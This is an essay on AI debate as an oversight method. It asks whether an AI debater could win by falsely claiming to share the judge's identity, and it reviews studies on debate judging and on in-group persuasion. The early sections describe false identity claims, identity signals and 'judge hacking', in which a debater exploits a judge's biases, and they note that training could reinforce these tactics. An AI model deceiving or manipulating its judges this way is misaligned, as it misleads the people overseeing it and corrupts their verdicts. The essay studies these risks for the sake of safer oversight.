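# In-group messengers and AI debaters who claim to share the judge's identity

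## How AI debate works and why the speaker's identity can matter

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The aim is to help the judge correctly answer questions that the judge could not have answered alone. Suppose a nurse is judging a debate about whether a surgical wound heals better when staff change its dressing every day or leave it in place for several days. Both debaters cite trials and describe how infections start. Then one writes, "As a fellow nurse, I have seen what daily changes do to new skin." The judge may give this sentence weight even though it adds no trial or mechanism and is false, since a language model wrote it.

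People often find a message more persuasive when they believe it comes from a member of their own group. It is not known whether a debater could win because of this tendency, or whether telling the judge that the debater is an AI would remove the advantage. Researchers do not appear to have tested how human judges respond to an openly identified AI debater that claims to share their identity. The evidence therefore has to come from related cases: human messengers, AI accounts that hid that they were AI, visibly labelled AI systems, and language models serving as judges. A result from one of these may not hold in another.

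### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its simplest form, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge might be told, for example, to pick the agent that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, users can skip the debate and read only the answer.

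In one example, two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a question about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, not a full list of arguments about either place.

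The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' explicit assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a false statement makes it easy for the opponent to win, and the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The one formal experiment in their paper supported it in a very simple case. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, each revealing a few pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest and a lying program chose the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to its false digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The experiment could not test appeals to the judge's identity, because a classifier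 has no profession or nationality.

Later experimenters have usually assigned the answers, so that one debater must defend the wrong one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this mainly with human debaters, who had read a short story that the judge had not. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time. They then took turns with the judge, revealing short verified quotations from the story, until the judge chose to stop. On each turn the judge gave a probability for each answer, and a debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability for their answer. A quotation or a manner of speaking could therefore raise a debater's score if it made the judge more confident in their answer. Participants could not see who the others were until they had filled in a feedback form at the end, which removed much of the influence that a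 name or reputation might have had.

The same work introduced consultancy, the method usually compared with debate. A single expert argues for one answer, and the judge questions the expert before deciding. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and judges were right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. This comparison may overstate debate's advantage because, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes, a consultant who must be wrong half the time is probably a weak baseline. Its experiments also include an open version in which the consultant chooses its answer. In the earlier experiments that *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

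*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who asks one chatbot a question and then decides whether to accept the reply is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. If the chatbot claims to be a nurse, there is no opponent with a reason to dispute the claim.

### Invoking the judge's group

A person's in-group is any group they consider their own, and an out-group is one they consider other. Which groups these are depends on which distinction is salient at the time. The judge in the example may think of herself as a nurse while she reads about dressings and as a parent or a Scot on some other question. A source effect is the difference in persuasion that comes from who the audience thinks is speaking, with the message held constant. An experimenter can measure this by giving two sets of readers the same text under different bylines.

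A debater can make an identity claim by stating that it belongs to the judge's group ("as a nurse, I"). It can also send an identity signal, which is wording, references or style that suggest membership without stating it, such as ward slang or a complaint about twelve-hour shifts. Or it can use an in-group endorsement by quoting or citing a real member of the group, which doesn't require the debater to be a member.

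Of these, the endorsement is the one that an AI system can clearly make truthfully. It is not truthful if the person quoted does not exist or did not say it, or if the quotation is unfair. The judge's instructions for mathematics debates in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warn that a debater might cite non-existent results as facts. A language model's claim to be a nurse is always false, whichever answer it supports, although "as a fellow language model" would be true before an AI judge. Identity signals, such as clinical shorthand, are harder to classify. They do not assert anything, and shorthand may be the clearest way to write for a nurse, but they mislead if the judge concludes that a nurse was writing.

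The form of the appeal also affects how the opponent can respond. If a debater claims to be a nurse, the opponent can reply in one sentence that the debater is an AI system and has never dressed a wound. Debate relies on this kind of easy refutation. A signal of shared identity contains no statement to deny. If the debater quotes a nurse's genuine endorsement, the opponent can only argue that the nurse is mistaken or unrepresentative. So the identity claim, the most blatant lie of the three, is probably the easiest to expose, though exposing it helps only if the judge can then disregard it.

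### Shortcuts and closer reading

The speaker's identity could sway the judge in two ways. A judge who is a nurse may accept a conclusion about wounds because another nurse holds it, and only skim the reasons. Or the judge may read more closely because a colleague's argument seems worth the effort, and then decide based on the reasons. Psychologists can tell these apart by varying the quality of the arguments. Readers who weigh the arguments themselves, which is called content-focused processing, find strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones. Argument quality makes little difference to readers who use the speaker's identity as a shortcut.

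Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested when people use mental shortcuts to judge a message. Her "heuristic" processing relies on simple rules, such as that people generally agree with people they like, while "systematic" processing examines the arguments. In her first experiment, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator who either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or said the opposite. He then gave two or six reasons for an unpopular proposal, either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session. The rest expected to discuss a different topic, so the opinions they formed from the interview had little consequence for them.

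Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale when given six reasons and by about 1.3 when given two, and the administrator's likability made no reliable difference. The likable administrator moved students with nothing at stake by 2.59 points and the unlikable one moved them by 1.18, while the number of reasons made no reliable difference. The likable administrator's effect on these students faded to 1.65 points about ten days later.

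The first experiment's evidence is weaker than those comparisons suggest, because a direct test of whether the two sets of students differed in their reliance on the reasons, or on the speaker, was not significant (p = .24 and .25). A second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, did find a difference. It compared one reason from a likable speaker with five reasons from an unlikable one. Students who read that the trimester system would start years later, in 1985, moved 4.68 points for the likable speaker and 2.18 for the unlikable one. Students who read that it would start in 1981 moved 2.78 points for the likable speaker and 3.73 for the unlikable one, but this gap was too small to be reliable by itself.

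Chaiken varied the speaker's likability rather than group membership, although her second experiment came close to varying membership by having the likable speaker praise Toronto and its university at the expense of a rival in Vancouver. In the first experiment, students also rated the likable administrator as more expert and more trustworthy, and perceived expertise tracked their change of opinion better than attractiveness did. She also varied the number of reasons, not their strength. Her results illustrate only the shortcut, because the administrator's likability had little effect on how long students read or how many arguments they remembered, so it did not make them read more closely. Testing whether an in-group speaker can do that requires pairing such speakers with strong and weak arguments, as psychologists later did with student groups.

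It is unclear which kind of processing a debate judge would use. Chaiken expected people to work through the arguments when their opinion affects others, and gave jurors' verdicts as an example, which suggests that a conscientious judge would do the same. But she also tentatively suggested that even involved readers rely on the speaker when the arguments give them too little to go on. Debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot settle alone, and a nurse reading two well-argued but conflicting accounts of the same trials might have too little to go on.

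### Errors that help either side

A judge who takes the shortcut makes a truth-independent error, one that helps whichever side triggers it, whether or not that side is right. A false identity claim fits this description well, because a debater can make it as easily when defending a correct answer as when defending a wrong one.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to isolate errors of this kind. They generated AI debates about four detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four rhetorical treatments: an early framing meant to anchor the judge, fallacious reasoning, professional-sounding jargon, or extra length. The treated side accused the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 people judged one debate.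 On average, they shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the treated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving a treatment from one side to the other would therefore change a side's chance of winning by about 17 points.

The figure warrants caution because none of the four treatments had a significant effect alone. The team also kept only those rewritten debates in which at least one of six AI judges had moved towards the treated side and none had moved away, so the figure covers only rewrites that had already shown promise. None of the four treatments was an identity claim. Jargon comes closest, since it works by making a debater sound like a professional, much as an identity signal might. Its estimated effect was 7.2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

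Systematic human errors worry designers of debate more than careless ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that enough samples will average out random mistakes, but where people are systematically wrong, the protocol has to find different questions to ask them. It adds that trained debaters might steer the judge towards an unusual set of questions that humans mostly answer wrongly. The digit experiment of Irving and colleagues showed the same problem on a small scale. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, whereas the successful lies clustered on eights and nines, because debaters could easily get the classifier to label a five as an eight or a four as a nine.

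Training would make this worse if claiming the judge's profession wins debates, because rewarding the winner would strengthen the habit of claiming it. Researchers call exploiting a judge's weaknesses in this way judge hacking. Models already adapt to information about the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave debaters a description of the judge, and the debaters tended to choose the position that suited the judge over the one they had favoured beforehand. Still, errors unrelated to which side is right need not outweigh the arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges became more accurate after reading debates, and in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges did better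 with debate than with consultancy.

The consequences are different if "as a fellow nurse" only makes the judge examine that debater's arguments more carefully. Good arguments then become more persuasive and bad ones less so, and a debater with a poor case would be unwise to use the phrase. This could even improve the verdict, provided that the better arguments tend to be on the side of the truth, as debate assumes. It could also do harm if the judge reads only one side this carefully and overlooks a good point on the other.

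### When membership is evidence

Not all attention to the speaker is a mistake. A nurse who has changed thousands of dressings may know things that the published trials leave out, and a judge who gives her word some extra weight is reasoning well. Shared membership can also be a sign that the speaker wants the same outcome as the judge. Bayes' rule gives the weight that a claim of membership deserves:

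odds that the speaker is right, after the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim | speaker is right) / P(claim | speaker is wrong)

Where someone checks credentials, the ratio at the end can be well above 1, because people with nursing experience are probably right about dressings more often than people without it. An AI debater can claim this experience just as easily for either answer. If it is equally likely to make the claim for either one, the ratio is 1 and the claim should not change the judge's view. If debaters make the claim mostly when their arguments are weak, the ratio is below 1 and the claim should count against them.

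When an AI debater falsely claims to be a nurse, a judge who responds to it as she would to a colleague gives its claims the weight that real nurses earned through training and years on the wards. If the debater says "I have seen what daily changes do," it is also reporting observations that nobody made and that neither the judge nor the opponent can look up. An honest in-group endorsement deserves some weight because it draws on a real nurse's experience, as long as the debater has not searched for the one nurse in fifty who agrees.

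## Laboratory experiments with student groups

Around 1990, psychologists began pairing in-group and out-group speakers with strong and weak arguments, usually by giving university students a short message to read. These experiments come closest to testing whether a debater who says "as a fellow nurse" would make a judge read more closely or less. The effect seems to depend on what readers know beforehand and on whether the shared group is relevant to the issue. All the participants believed the speakers were human.

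### Strong and weak arguments from one's own university

Mackie, Worth and Asuncion (1990), in *Processing of Persuasive In-Group Messages*, gave students a message from a student at their own university or at another one. Wyer (2010) reports in *Selective Self-Categorization* that one of the issues was whether colleges should stop using the SAT, a standardised admissions test. Some messages contained strong arguments and others weak ones, so the researchers could see whether readers were weighing the arguments.

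In this research, a "strong" argument is one that students find convincing, whether or not it is true. Experimenters usually test arguments on other students first and call an argument strong if it draws favourable thoughts and high ratings. Van Knippenberg and Wilke (1992), in *Prototypicality of arguments and conformity to ingroup norms*, chose their arguments about university entrance exams this way. One strong argument against the exams was that a single test cannot represent a person's abilities. A weak argument in favour was that it is perfectly normal to have to prove you can meet the requirements.

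In the first study by Mackie's team, strong messages from the in-group changed students' attitudes more than weak ones did, while messages from the out-group failed to persuade whether they were strong or weak. So the students judged an in-group speaker's arguments on their merits rather than simply siding with their own university. Van Knippenberg and Wilke report that in their own 1991 experiments, argument quality also affected attitudes only when the arguments came from the in-group.

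If this held in debate, claiming to be a nurse would not make a weak case persuasive, but the judge might not properly consider the arguments of an honest opponent they see as an outsider.

The results were less reassuring in the second study, where Mackie's team also varied whether the issue concerned the students' own group. When it did, students again responded to the quality of the in-group speaker's arguments. When the issue did not concern their group, shared membership was least relevant, yet students tended to use it as a shortcut, accepting the in-group speaker's position whether the arguments were strong or weak.

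### Whether the group has to be relevant

Self-categorization theory, which John Turner and colleagues set out in 1987, offers an explanation of why people are persuaded by members of their own group. People sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as members of a group. When a group membership is salient, they see themselves as more or less interchangeable with its other members and pay more attention to what they have in common. As Wyer explains, this could lead people to take the shortcut, because they may assume that they will agree with someone so similar to them, or to read more closely, because they may expect a fellow member's message to be informative.

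The theory also predicts when this will happen. A university professor discussing grades with students is likely to think of herself as a professor, but less likely to if the conversation turns to training dogs. Wyer reasoned that an in-group speaker should have an advantage only when the group is relevant to the issue.

To test this, she recruited 95 Democratic and Republican students at the University of Illinois and gave each a message that supposedly came from one of the two parties. Some messages argued for or against legalising euthanasia, which she expected the students to see as a political issue. Others argued for or against raising the degree requirement from four years of credits to five, which she expected them to see as unrelated to party.

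Students rated their support from −3 to +3. Those who read a case for legalising euthanasia averaged 1.69 if it came from their own party and −0.88 if from the other. Those who read a case against it averaged 0.00 if it came from their own party and 1.75 if from the other. On degree requirements, which party the message came from made no reliable difference. Wyer reports that a second study also found an in-group advantage only when the group was relevant to the issue.

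Wyer's messages about euthanasia were all strong, so she could not tell whether students were reading their own party's arguments more carefully or just following the party. She also had no comparison group that read no message, so some of the gap may come from students reacting against the other party. Indeed, support for euthanasia was highest among students who had read the other party's case against it.

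Wyer's result doesn't fit well with the second study by Mackie's team. Both found that the group's relevance matters, but when the group was irrelevant, Mackie's students followed it uncritically and Wyer's ignored it. The choice of groups may explain the difference. Students might see someone at their own university as a sensible guide to many things that students disagree about, whereas a political party has no obvious authority on how many credits a degree should take. This is a guess, and the experiments differ in other ways.

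Being a nurse is plainly relevant to the debate about dressings, so both sets of results suggest that claiming to be one could affect the judge. If a debater instead mentions being a fellow Scot, Mackie's second study suggests that the judge might use this as a shortcut, while Wyer's results suggest that it would have no effect.

Factors other than relevance influence whether people think as group members. Wyer says that how strongly they identify with the group matters, citing McGarty, Haslam and colleagues (1994) among her evidence. She also lists uncertainty, which a debate judge is likely to feel.

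### Knowing the speaker's position in advance

In 1992 Mackie, Gastardo-Conaco and Skelly found that students who learned the speaker's position before reading the arguments accepted the in-group's position regardless of argument quality, while those who learned it only afterwards weighed the content. In Wyer's account, readers who already know their group's position can adopt it straight away, while readers who don't have to work through the message to find it.

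A debate judge normally knows each side's position from the start, because the debaters open by stating their answers. If the 1992 result carries over to debates, which Mackie's team did not study, the judge is in the condition that favours the shortcut. An organiser could remove mentions of the speaker's identity, but could hardly hide which answer a debater is defending while the judge reads the arguments for it.

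There are reasons to doubt that this finding fully carries over to AI debate. Wyer's explanation relies on readers learning what their group thinks, and a debater who claims to be a nurse provides only one nurse's opinion. The debater may also make the claim late, after the judge has begun to weigh the reasons. The judge also sees an opposing case and might compare the two sets of arguments.

Van Knippenberg and Wilke's first experiment, which gave 95 psychology students at the University of Leiden both sides of an issue, is the closest of these designs to a debate. A few weeks after recording their opinions on entrance exams, the students sat alone in cubicles and read three arguments for the exams and three against on a computer. They believed that fellow psychology students had supplied all six. The experimenters labelled one set as representative of the group's opinion and the other as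 not representative. They varied which side was called representative and, separately, whether each side's arguments were strong or weak.

The students moved towards the side labelled as their group's. On a 31-point scale, where higher numbers meant more support for the exams, they averaged 15.4 when the group supposedly favoured the exams and 11.8 when it supposedly opposed them. Argument quality had no statistically reliable effect on their attitudes, so hearing both sides did not stop the group's opinion from influencing them.

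The label also changed how good the arguments seemed. When the group supposedly opposed exams, students rated the arguments against exams at 4.85 out of 7 and the arguments in favour at 3.64. When the group supposedly supported exams, the ratings were 3.54 and 4.42. Students also remembered more of the three arguments against exams when those had the label (1.78, compared with 1.28 without it). This would make the influence hard to spot in a debate, because a judge who had followed her group could sincerely report that its side had the better arguments and recall them in support of her verdict.

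The experiment does not show that these students ignored the arguments. Other students had rated the strong arguments for exams above the weak ones in advance, but the participants rated them about equally, so half of the test of argument quality did not work as planned. When the group supposedly favoured exams, weak arguments against exams left students about 3.9 points more favourable to exams than strong ones did, a gap as large as the effect of the label. With only about 12 students in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of argument quality. Students' opinions of the arguments for exams also predicted their final attitudes, but only when the group supposedly favoured exams. Most students initially leaned against exams, and they may have examined the arguments more closely when their group seemed to disagree with them.

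The label in this experiment was closer to an in-group endorsement than to an identity claim, since students learned from it what their group thought, not who was speaking. A debater might produce a similar effect on a nurse by truthfully citing a survey of nurses.

### Speakers who argue against their own group

People generally expect others to side with their own group. A debater could try to exploit this by claiming to belong to a group whose interests seem to conflict with its position. For example, a debater arguing for daily dressing changes, which make more work for nurses, might claim to be a nurse. The judge might then trust the debater more because it appears to put patients first.

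Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, found that students trusted a writer more when he argued against his own interest, but not when he argued against his group's. In their first experiment, 66 students at Ohio State University read the opening of an essay about who should receive a scholarship. The writer argued for himself, for another finalist, for a group he belonged to, or for a group he did not belong to. Students rated his trustworthiness from −3 to +3. A writer who gave up his own chance of the scholarship scored 1.86, compared with 0.83 for one who asked for it himself. A writer who argued against his group's interest scored 0.87 and one who argued for it scored 1.36, but this difference was not reliable. Students were surprised when a writer argued against his group, and Petty and colleagues suggest that such a person can seem either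 unbiased or disloyal.

In the second experiment, 288 students read an article in favour of free tuition for certain students in exchange for work at the university. The writer was either a Black student whose parents had not attended the university or a White student whose parents had, and the scheme would benefit either minority students or the children of alumni. The strong version of the article suggested spending the savings on research and outstanding professors, while the weak version suggested paint, mowing machinery and flowers.

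| Average attitude to the scheme (1 to 9) | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Writer argued for his own group | 5.04 | 4.83 |
| Writer argued for the other group | 5.94 | 4.65 |

Argument quality made a reliable difference only when the writer argued for the other group, which suggests that surprise made students read more closely. This pattern came from students who do not particularly enjoy thinking hard, because those who enjoy it distinguished strong arguments from weak ones whichever group the writer favoured.

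This kind of claim would help a debater most when backed by good arguments. In the experiment, arguing for the other group raised attitudes by 0.90 points when the arguments were strong and lowered them by 0.18 when they were weak. However, the students did not belong to either of the groups competing for money, so a nurse reading a supposed colleague's argument for more work might feel the disloyalty more strongly than they did.

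### Judges who have no view of their own

A judge with no prior opinion on a question has nothing to weigh against the speaker's identity. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) provides indirect evidence on whether this makes people easier to sway. The paper combines experiments that attributed the same message to either a credible or a non-credible source and then measured attitudes at least twice. It covers 53 sets of results from about 4,500 people, excluding one outlier.

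They expressed the difference in persuasion in standard deviations, which allows comparison between experiments with different scales. The table gives the effect immediately after the message, with the later measurement in brackets. The two measurements were about two weeks apart on average.

| | Low or moderate knowledge of the topic | High knowledge of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude | 0.75 (0.35) | 0.46 (0.29) |
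| Prior attitude | 0.33 (0.19) | 0.24 (0.16) |

Credibility had by far the largest immediate effect on people who had no opinion and little knowledge. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the effect of 0.75 means that a random reader of the credible source would end up more persuaded than a random reader of the other source about 70% of the time. With an effect of 0.33, this would happen about 59% of the time, and with no effect, 50%.

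A judge without a prior view does appear to be more influenced by a source's credibility, and debate often puts judges in that position. But Kumkale and colleagues had two coders infer from each topic whether participants were likely to have an opinion, rather than randomly assigning people to have one. Topics such as a fictitious product also differ from topics such as gun control in many other ways. Credibility is also not the same as shared group membership, though the two are related. On euthanasia, Wyer's students rated their own party and its message higher for knowledge, trustworthiness and strength than the other party and its message.

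Repetition in debate might reduce the influence of a debater's credibility on the judge. Among people with no prior attitude, the effect of credibility was 0.78 if they saw the message once and 0.53 if they saw it more than once, although this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Debaters often return to the same arguments, which may give the judge a similar chance to form an opinion from the reasons.

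Telling judges that their verdict matters may be less useful. In Chaiken's first experiment, students with something at stake responded to the number of reasons and not to the speaker's likability. Yet Kumkale and colleagues found that credibility had about the same effect on people with prior attitudes whether the topic mattered to them (0.33) or not (0.31). They left out Chaiken's experiments because her article lacked the statistics they needed. For people without prior attitudes, only two sets of results involved topics that mattered to them, too few to settle the question.

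Delaying the verdict might reduce the speaker's influence more. Among people with neither an opinion nor much knowledge, the effect fell from 0.75 to 0.35 over time, while persuasion by messages with no named source hardly faded. A judge who votes as soon as the debate ends votes when the speaker's influence is strongest. Asking the judge again two weeks later might show how much the verdict depended on the speaker, though few organisations would want to wait that long for every answer.

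### Following the group into an obvious mistake

In the experiments described so far, students gave opinions on matters with no agreed answer, whereas debate judges are supposed to find the correct answer. *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) examined how shared group membership affects judgments that are plainly right or wrong, using a design that researchers have since tried on language models.

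They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people said which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several others, who were secretly working for the experimenter, give the same wrong answer. Jetten and Hornsey (2014) recount in *The line between conformity and resistance* that people who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but 76% of Asch's participants went along with the wrong answer at least once. Overall, his participants still resisted about twice as often as they conformed.

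Abrams and colleagues had 50 psychology students do the task after three confederates, whom the experimenter introduced as either fellow psychology students or ancient history students. The confederates gave the same wrong answer on 9 of the 18 trials. Some participants answered aloud, while others wrote their answers privately, on the pretext that the experimenter needed someone to keep the record. *Abrams et al (1990)*, a summary for students, gives the averages, which are easier to compare as percentages of those nine trials.

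| Wrong answers that matched the confederates' | In-group confederates | Out-group confederates |
|---|---|---|
| Participant answered aloud | 5.23 of 9 (58%) | 0.75 of 9 (8%) |
| Participant answered privately | 3.00 of 9 (33%) | 2.33 of 9 (26%) |

Across all four conditions, participants conformed on 138 of 432 occasions, or 32%. This is close to the one-third rate in Asch's original studies, where the experimenter did not contrast two groups. The gap between in-group and out-group was 50 percentage points when participants answered aloud, but only 7 points and not statistically significant when they answered in private.

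A debate judge usually reads alone, which is more like answering privately. Some of Asch's participants said they went along with the others to avoid looking foolish, and a judge reading alone has less reason to do so. This suggests the 58% figure would greatly overstate what a debater could achieve by claiming to be a nurse. Abrams's participants also faced three people who all agreed with each other, while a judge faces two debaters who disagree.

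But a debate judge usually cannot see the correct answer, as Asch's participants could by looking at the lines. Even so, some of them conformed because they decided that the group must be right and their own eyes wrong. A judge who cannot check the answer has more reason to think this way, even in private. Van Knippenberg and Wilke's students were alone in their cubicles when they moved towards their group's supposed opinion, on an issue they could not settle from anything in front of them.

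### How much weight small student samples can bear

In these experiments, people were fairly consistently easier to persuade when the speaker belonged to their own group and the group was relevant to the issue. Researchers found this in the United States and the Netherlands, using universities, fields of study and political parties as the groups. The results conflict on whether readers are persuaded by weighing the arguments, which is the question that matters most for debate.

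The size of the effect is also uncertain. Wyer compared the two parties' messages in favour of euthanasia among 24 students and found a difference of 1.70 standard deviations. Among another 24 students, the difference for messages against it was 1.39. With two groups of 12, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.2 standard deviations or larger, so small experiments that report a reliable effect tend to exaggerate it. The average immediate effect of credibility across the studies Kumkale and colleagues combined was 0.42, which is probably a safer starting point for estimating the effect of an identity claim, even though it measures something slightly different.

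Most participants were undergraduates who read about issues such as admissions tests and tuition, often for course credit. A nurse with twenty years of experience may identify with her profession far more strongly than a first-year student does with a university, and could be more receptive to a supposed colleague. But she would also know much more about wound dressings than these students knew about many of their topics, and credibility had less effect on people with more knowledge.

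## Health advice from doctors and public figures who share the audience's group

People deciding whether to give blood for a test or accept a vaccine have more at stake than the students in these experiments, who had little to lose if a speaker misled them about entrance exams. Several teams have tested whether people making such health decisions take advice more readily from someone who shares their race, party or religion. As in the earlier experiments, all the speakers were human.

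### A clinic in Oakland

*Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2019) tested whether Black men accept more preventive care from Black doctors. The researchers recruited 1,374 men in Oakland, California, mostly in barbershops, and offered each a free health screening and $50 for turning up. About half came to the clinic, and 637 completed the study. Those who came were poorer, less healthy and more often unemployed than those who didn't.

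At the clinic, each man sat in a private room with a tablet that randomly assigned him to a Black or a non-Black doctor. The 14 doctors were all male; six were Black and eight were white or Asian American. The tablet showed a large photograph of the assigned doctor in a white coat and a short description of his training, which was the same for every doctor. The man then chose from four screenings: blood pressure, body mass index, diabetes and cholesterol. The last two required a finger prick. The tablet also offered a flu shot, for which some men would receive $5 or $10. The man then met his doctor, who had instructions to encourage every service, and could change his choices before the doctor provided them.

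The table shows the percentage-point gap between men with Black doctors and men with non-Black doctors, first when they had seen only the doctor's photograph and then after they had met the doctor.

| Service | Final uptake with a non-Black doctor | Gap after the photograph | Gap after the meeting | p-value after the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 72% | 2.5 | 10.7 | 0.25 |
| Body mass index | 60% | 2.3 | 16.1 | 0.22 |
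| Diabetes | 42% | 5.0 | 20.4 | 0.04 |
| Cholesterol | 36% | 1.0 | 25.6 | 0.02 |
| Flu shot | 18% (no payment) | −0.9 | 10.0 | 0.05 |
| Average of the four screenings | 53% | 2.7 | 18.2 | 0.04 |

Because there were only 14 doctors, the p-values are based on relabelling them. Six of the 14 can be labelled "Black" in 3,003 ways, and the p-value is the share of these labellings that produce a gap larger than the real one. Based on these p-values, the gaps for blood pressure and body mass index could be due to chance, while the gaps for the services that involve a needle probably are not.

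### What the photograph could test

The men asked for more services from Black doctors only after talking with them, not when they first saw the doctor's face, so a simple preference for Black doctors or dislike of the others does not explain the gap. The men were paying attention to the tablet before they met the doctor, since an offer of $10 raised demand for the flu shot from about 20% to almost 50%. The evidence that the gap widened after the men talked to the doctor is stronger for the needle services (p = 0.02) than for the average of the four screenings (p = 0.12).

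The photograph result does not show that a bare signal of shared identity has no effect, because the men saw the photograph before the doctor had given any advice that his identity could make more persuasive. In the meeting, the men heard advice from a doctor of their own race or another, but what the doctors said could also differ. Alsan and colleagues gave them no script, partly because one might have made them seem less genuine. The trial therefore cannot fully separate two explanations: shared race may have made the same advice more believable, or the Black doctors may have talked to these men differently.

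Alsan and colleagues think that better communication explains most of the effect. Men with Black doctors were 10 percentage points more likely to try to discuss matters unrelated to the screening. They did not rate their doctors more highly on the feedback forms, which suggests that a general liking for Black doctors was not the cause. In a separate survey of 1,490 Black and white men, respondents chose a doctor of their own race about half the time when asked who was most qualified. When asked who would understand their concerns, nearly 65% of Black men and 70% of white men chose a doctor of their own race.

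City Journal's *Disastrous Push to Resegregate Health Care* calls the study "fatally flawed". That seems too strong, but six doctors could easily differ from another eight in warmth or persistence as well as race. The gap remained when Alsan and colleagues dropped the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one. They also note that 12 people of other backgrounds, excluded from the main analysis, were less likely to accept the services involving needles from Black doctors. That would be surprising if those doctors were better with everyone, though 12 people are too few to settle the matter. Before this study, a 2009 review of 30 observational studies had found the evidence on matching patients and doctors inconclusive.

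### Doctors reading the same script

Two online trials during the COVID-19 pandemic came closer to isolating the effect of the messenger, because doctors of different races read the same scripts on video.

*Comparison of Knowledge and Information-Seeking Behavior After General COVID-19 Public Health Messages* describes an experiment from May 2020 in which Alsan, Stanford and colleagues randomised 14,267 Black and Latinx adults in the United States. Most watched three short videos and then answered questions, while one in nine answered the questions first and served as the control group. The videos reduced the average number of mistakes about COVID-19 from 0.59 to 0.46 out of seven. Showing a doctor of the viewer's own race or ethnicity did not reduce mistakes further, though there was little room for improvement, since 73% of the control group made none.

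The researchers also offered participants ten links to more information. Black participants asked for 3.57 links on average after seeing Black doctors and 3.29 after seeing other doctors (p = 0.007). Latinx participants asked for about the same number whether or not the doctors were Latinx (3.46 and 3.48).

*Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity* (Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo et al., 2021) describes a similar trial, run that summer with Black and white adults who had no college degree. Of the 20,460 people randomised, 18,223 finished the survey. The control group watched doctors talk about topics such as sleep and sugar. The COVID-19 videos cut mistakes from 2.41 to 2.14 out of ten and raised the amount people would pay for good masks from $14.07 to $14.58. The doctor's race had no reliable effect on these outcomes among either Black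 or white participants.

Torres and colleagues estimated that a Black doctor increased Black participants' requests for links by 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from an 8% decrease to a 17% increase. They contrast this result with the earlier trial's, but the two are compatible, since the earlier estimate of an 8.5% increase falls well inside that interval. Matching may have a small effect, or none, on how much Black viewers want to know.

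Both trials also tested whether a speaker could appeal to a group by acknowledging its difficulties, which does not require belonging to it. In the May trial, some doctors acknowledged racism in health care, fear of deportation or economic hardship. In the summer trial, some participants first heard an actor read a statement against racism from the American Medical Association. Neither kind of acknowledgement reliably changed what people knew or how many links they requested. A more specific acknowledgement may work better. In an experiment by Dhanani and colleagues, described in the review *Interventions employed to address vaccine hesitancy among Black populations* (2024), Black participants were less hesitant about vaccination after reading about past abuses in medical research and about current safeguards, which are a reason to trust the vaccine no matter who describes them.

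The effects in the video studies are much smaller than in Oakland. The men in Oakland could ask questions and decided on the spot whether to let the doctor draw blood, while the video viewers listened to a recording and then took a quiz. A judge reading a written debate is probably more like the video viewers, although in some versions of debate the judge can question the debaters.

### Endorsements from party leaders

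Political leaders with no medical expertise can still influence people's views on health. Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, divided 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans into three groups. One saw a video and a short essay in which Republican leaders endorsed COVID-19 vaccination, another saw a version in which Democratic leaders endorsed it, and a control group saw neutral material.

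Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than the control group and 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic endorsement. Comparison with the control group, which Wyer's experiment lacked, shows that most of the gap between the two endorsements came from people following their own party rather than reacting against the other. There was some backlash on other measures, however, and Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement were less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

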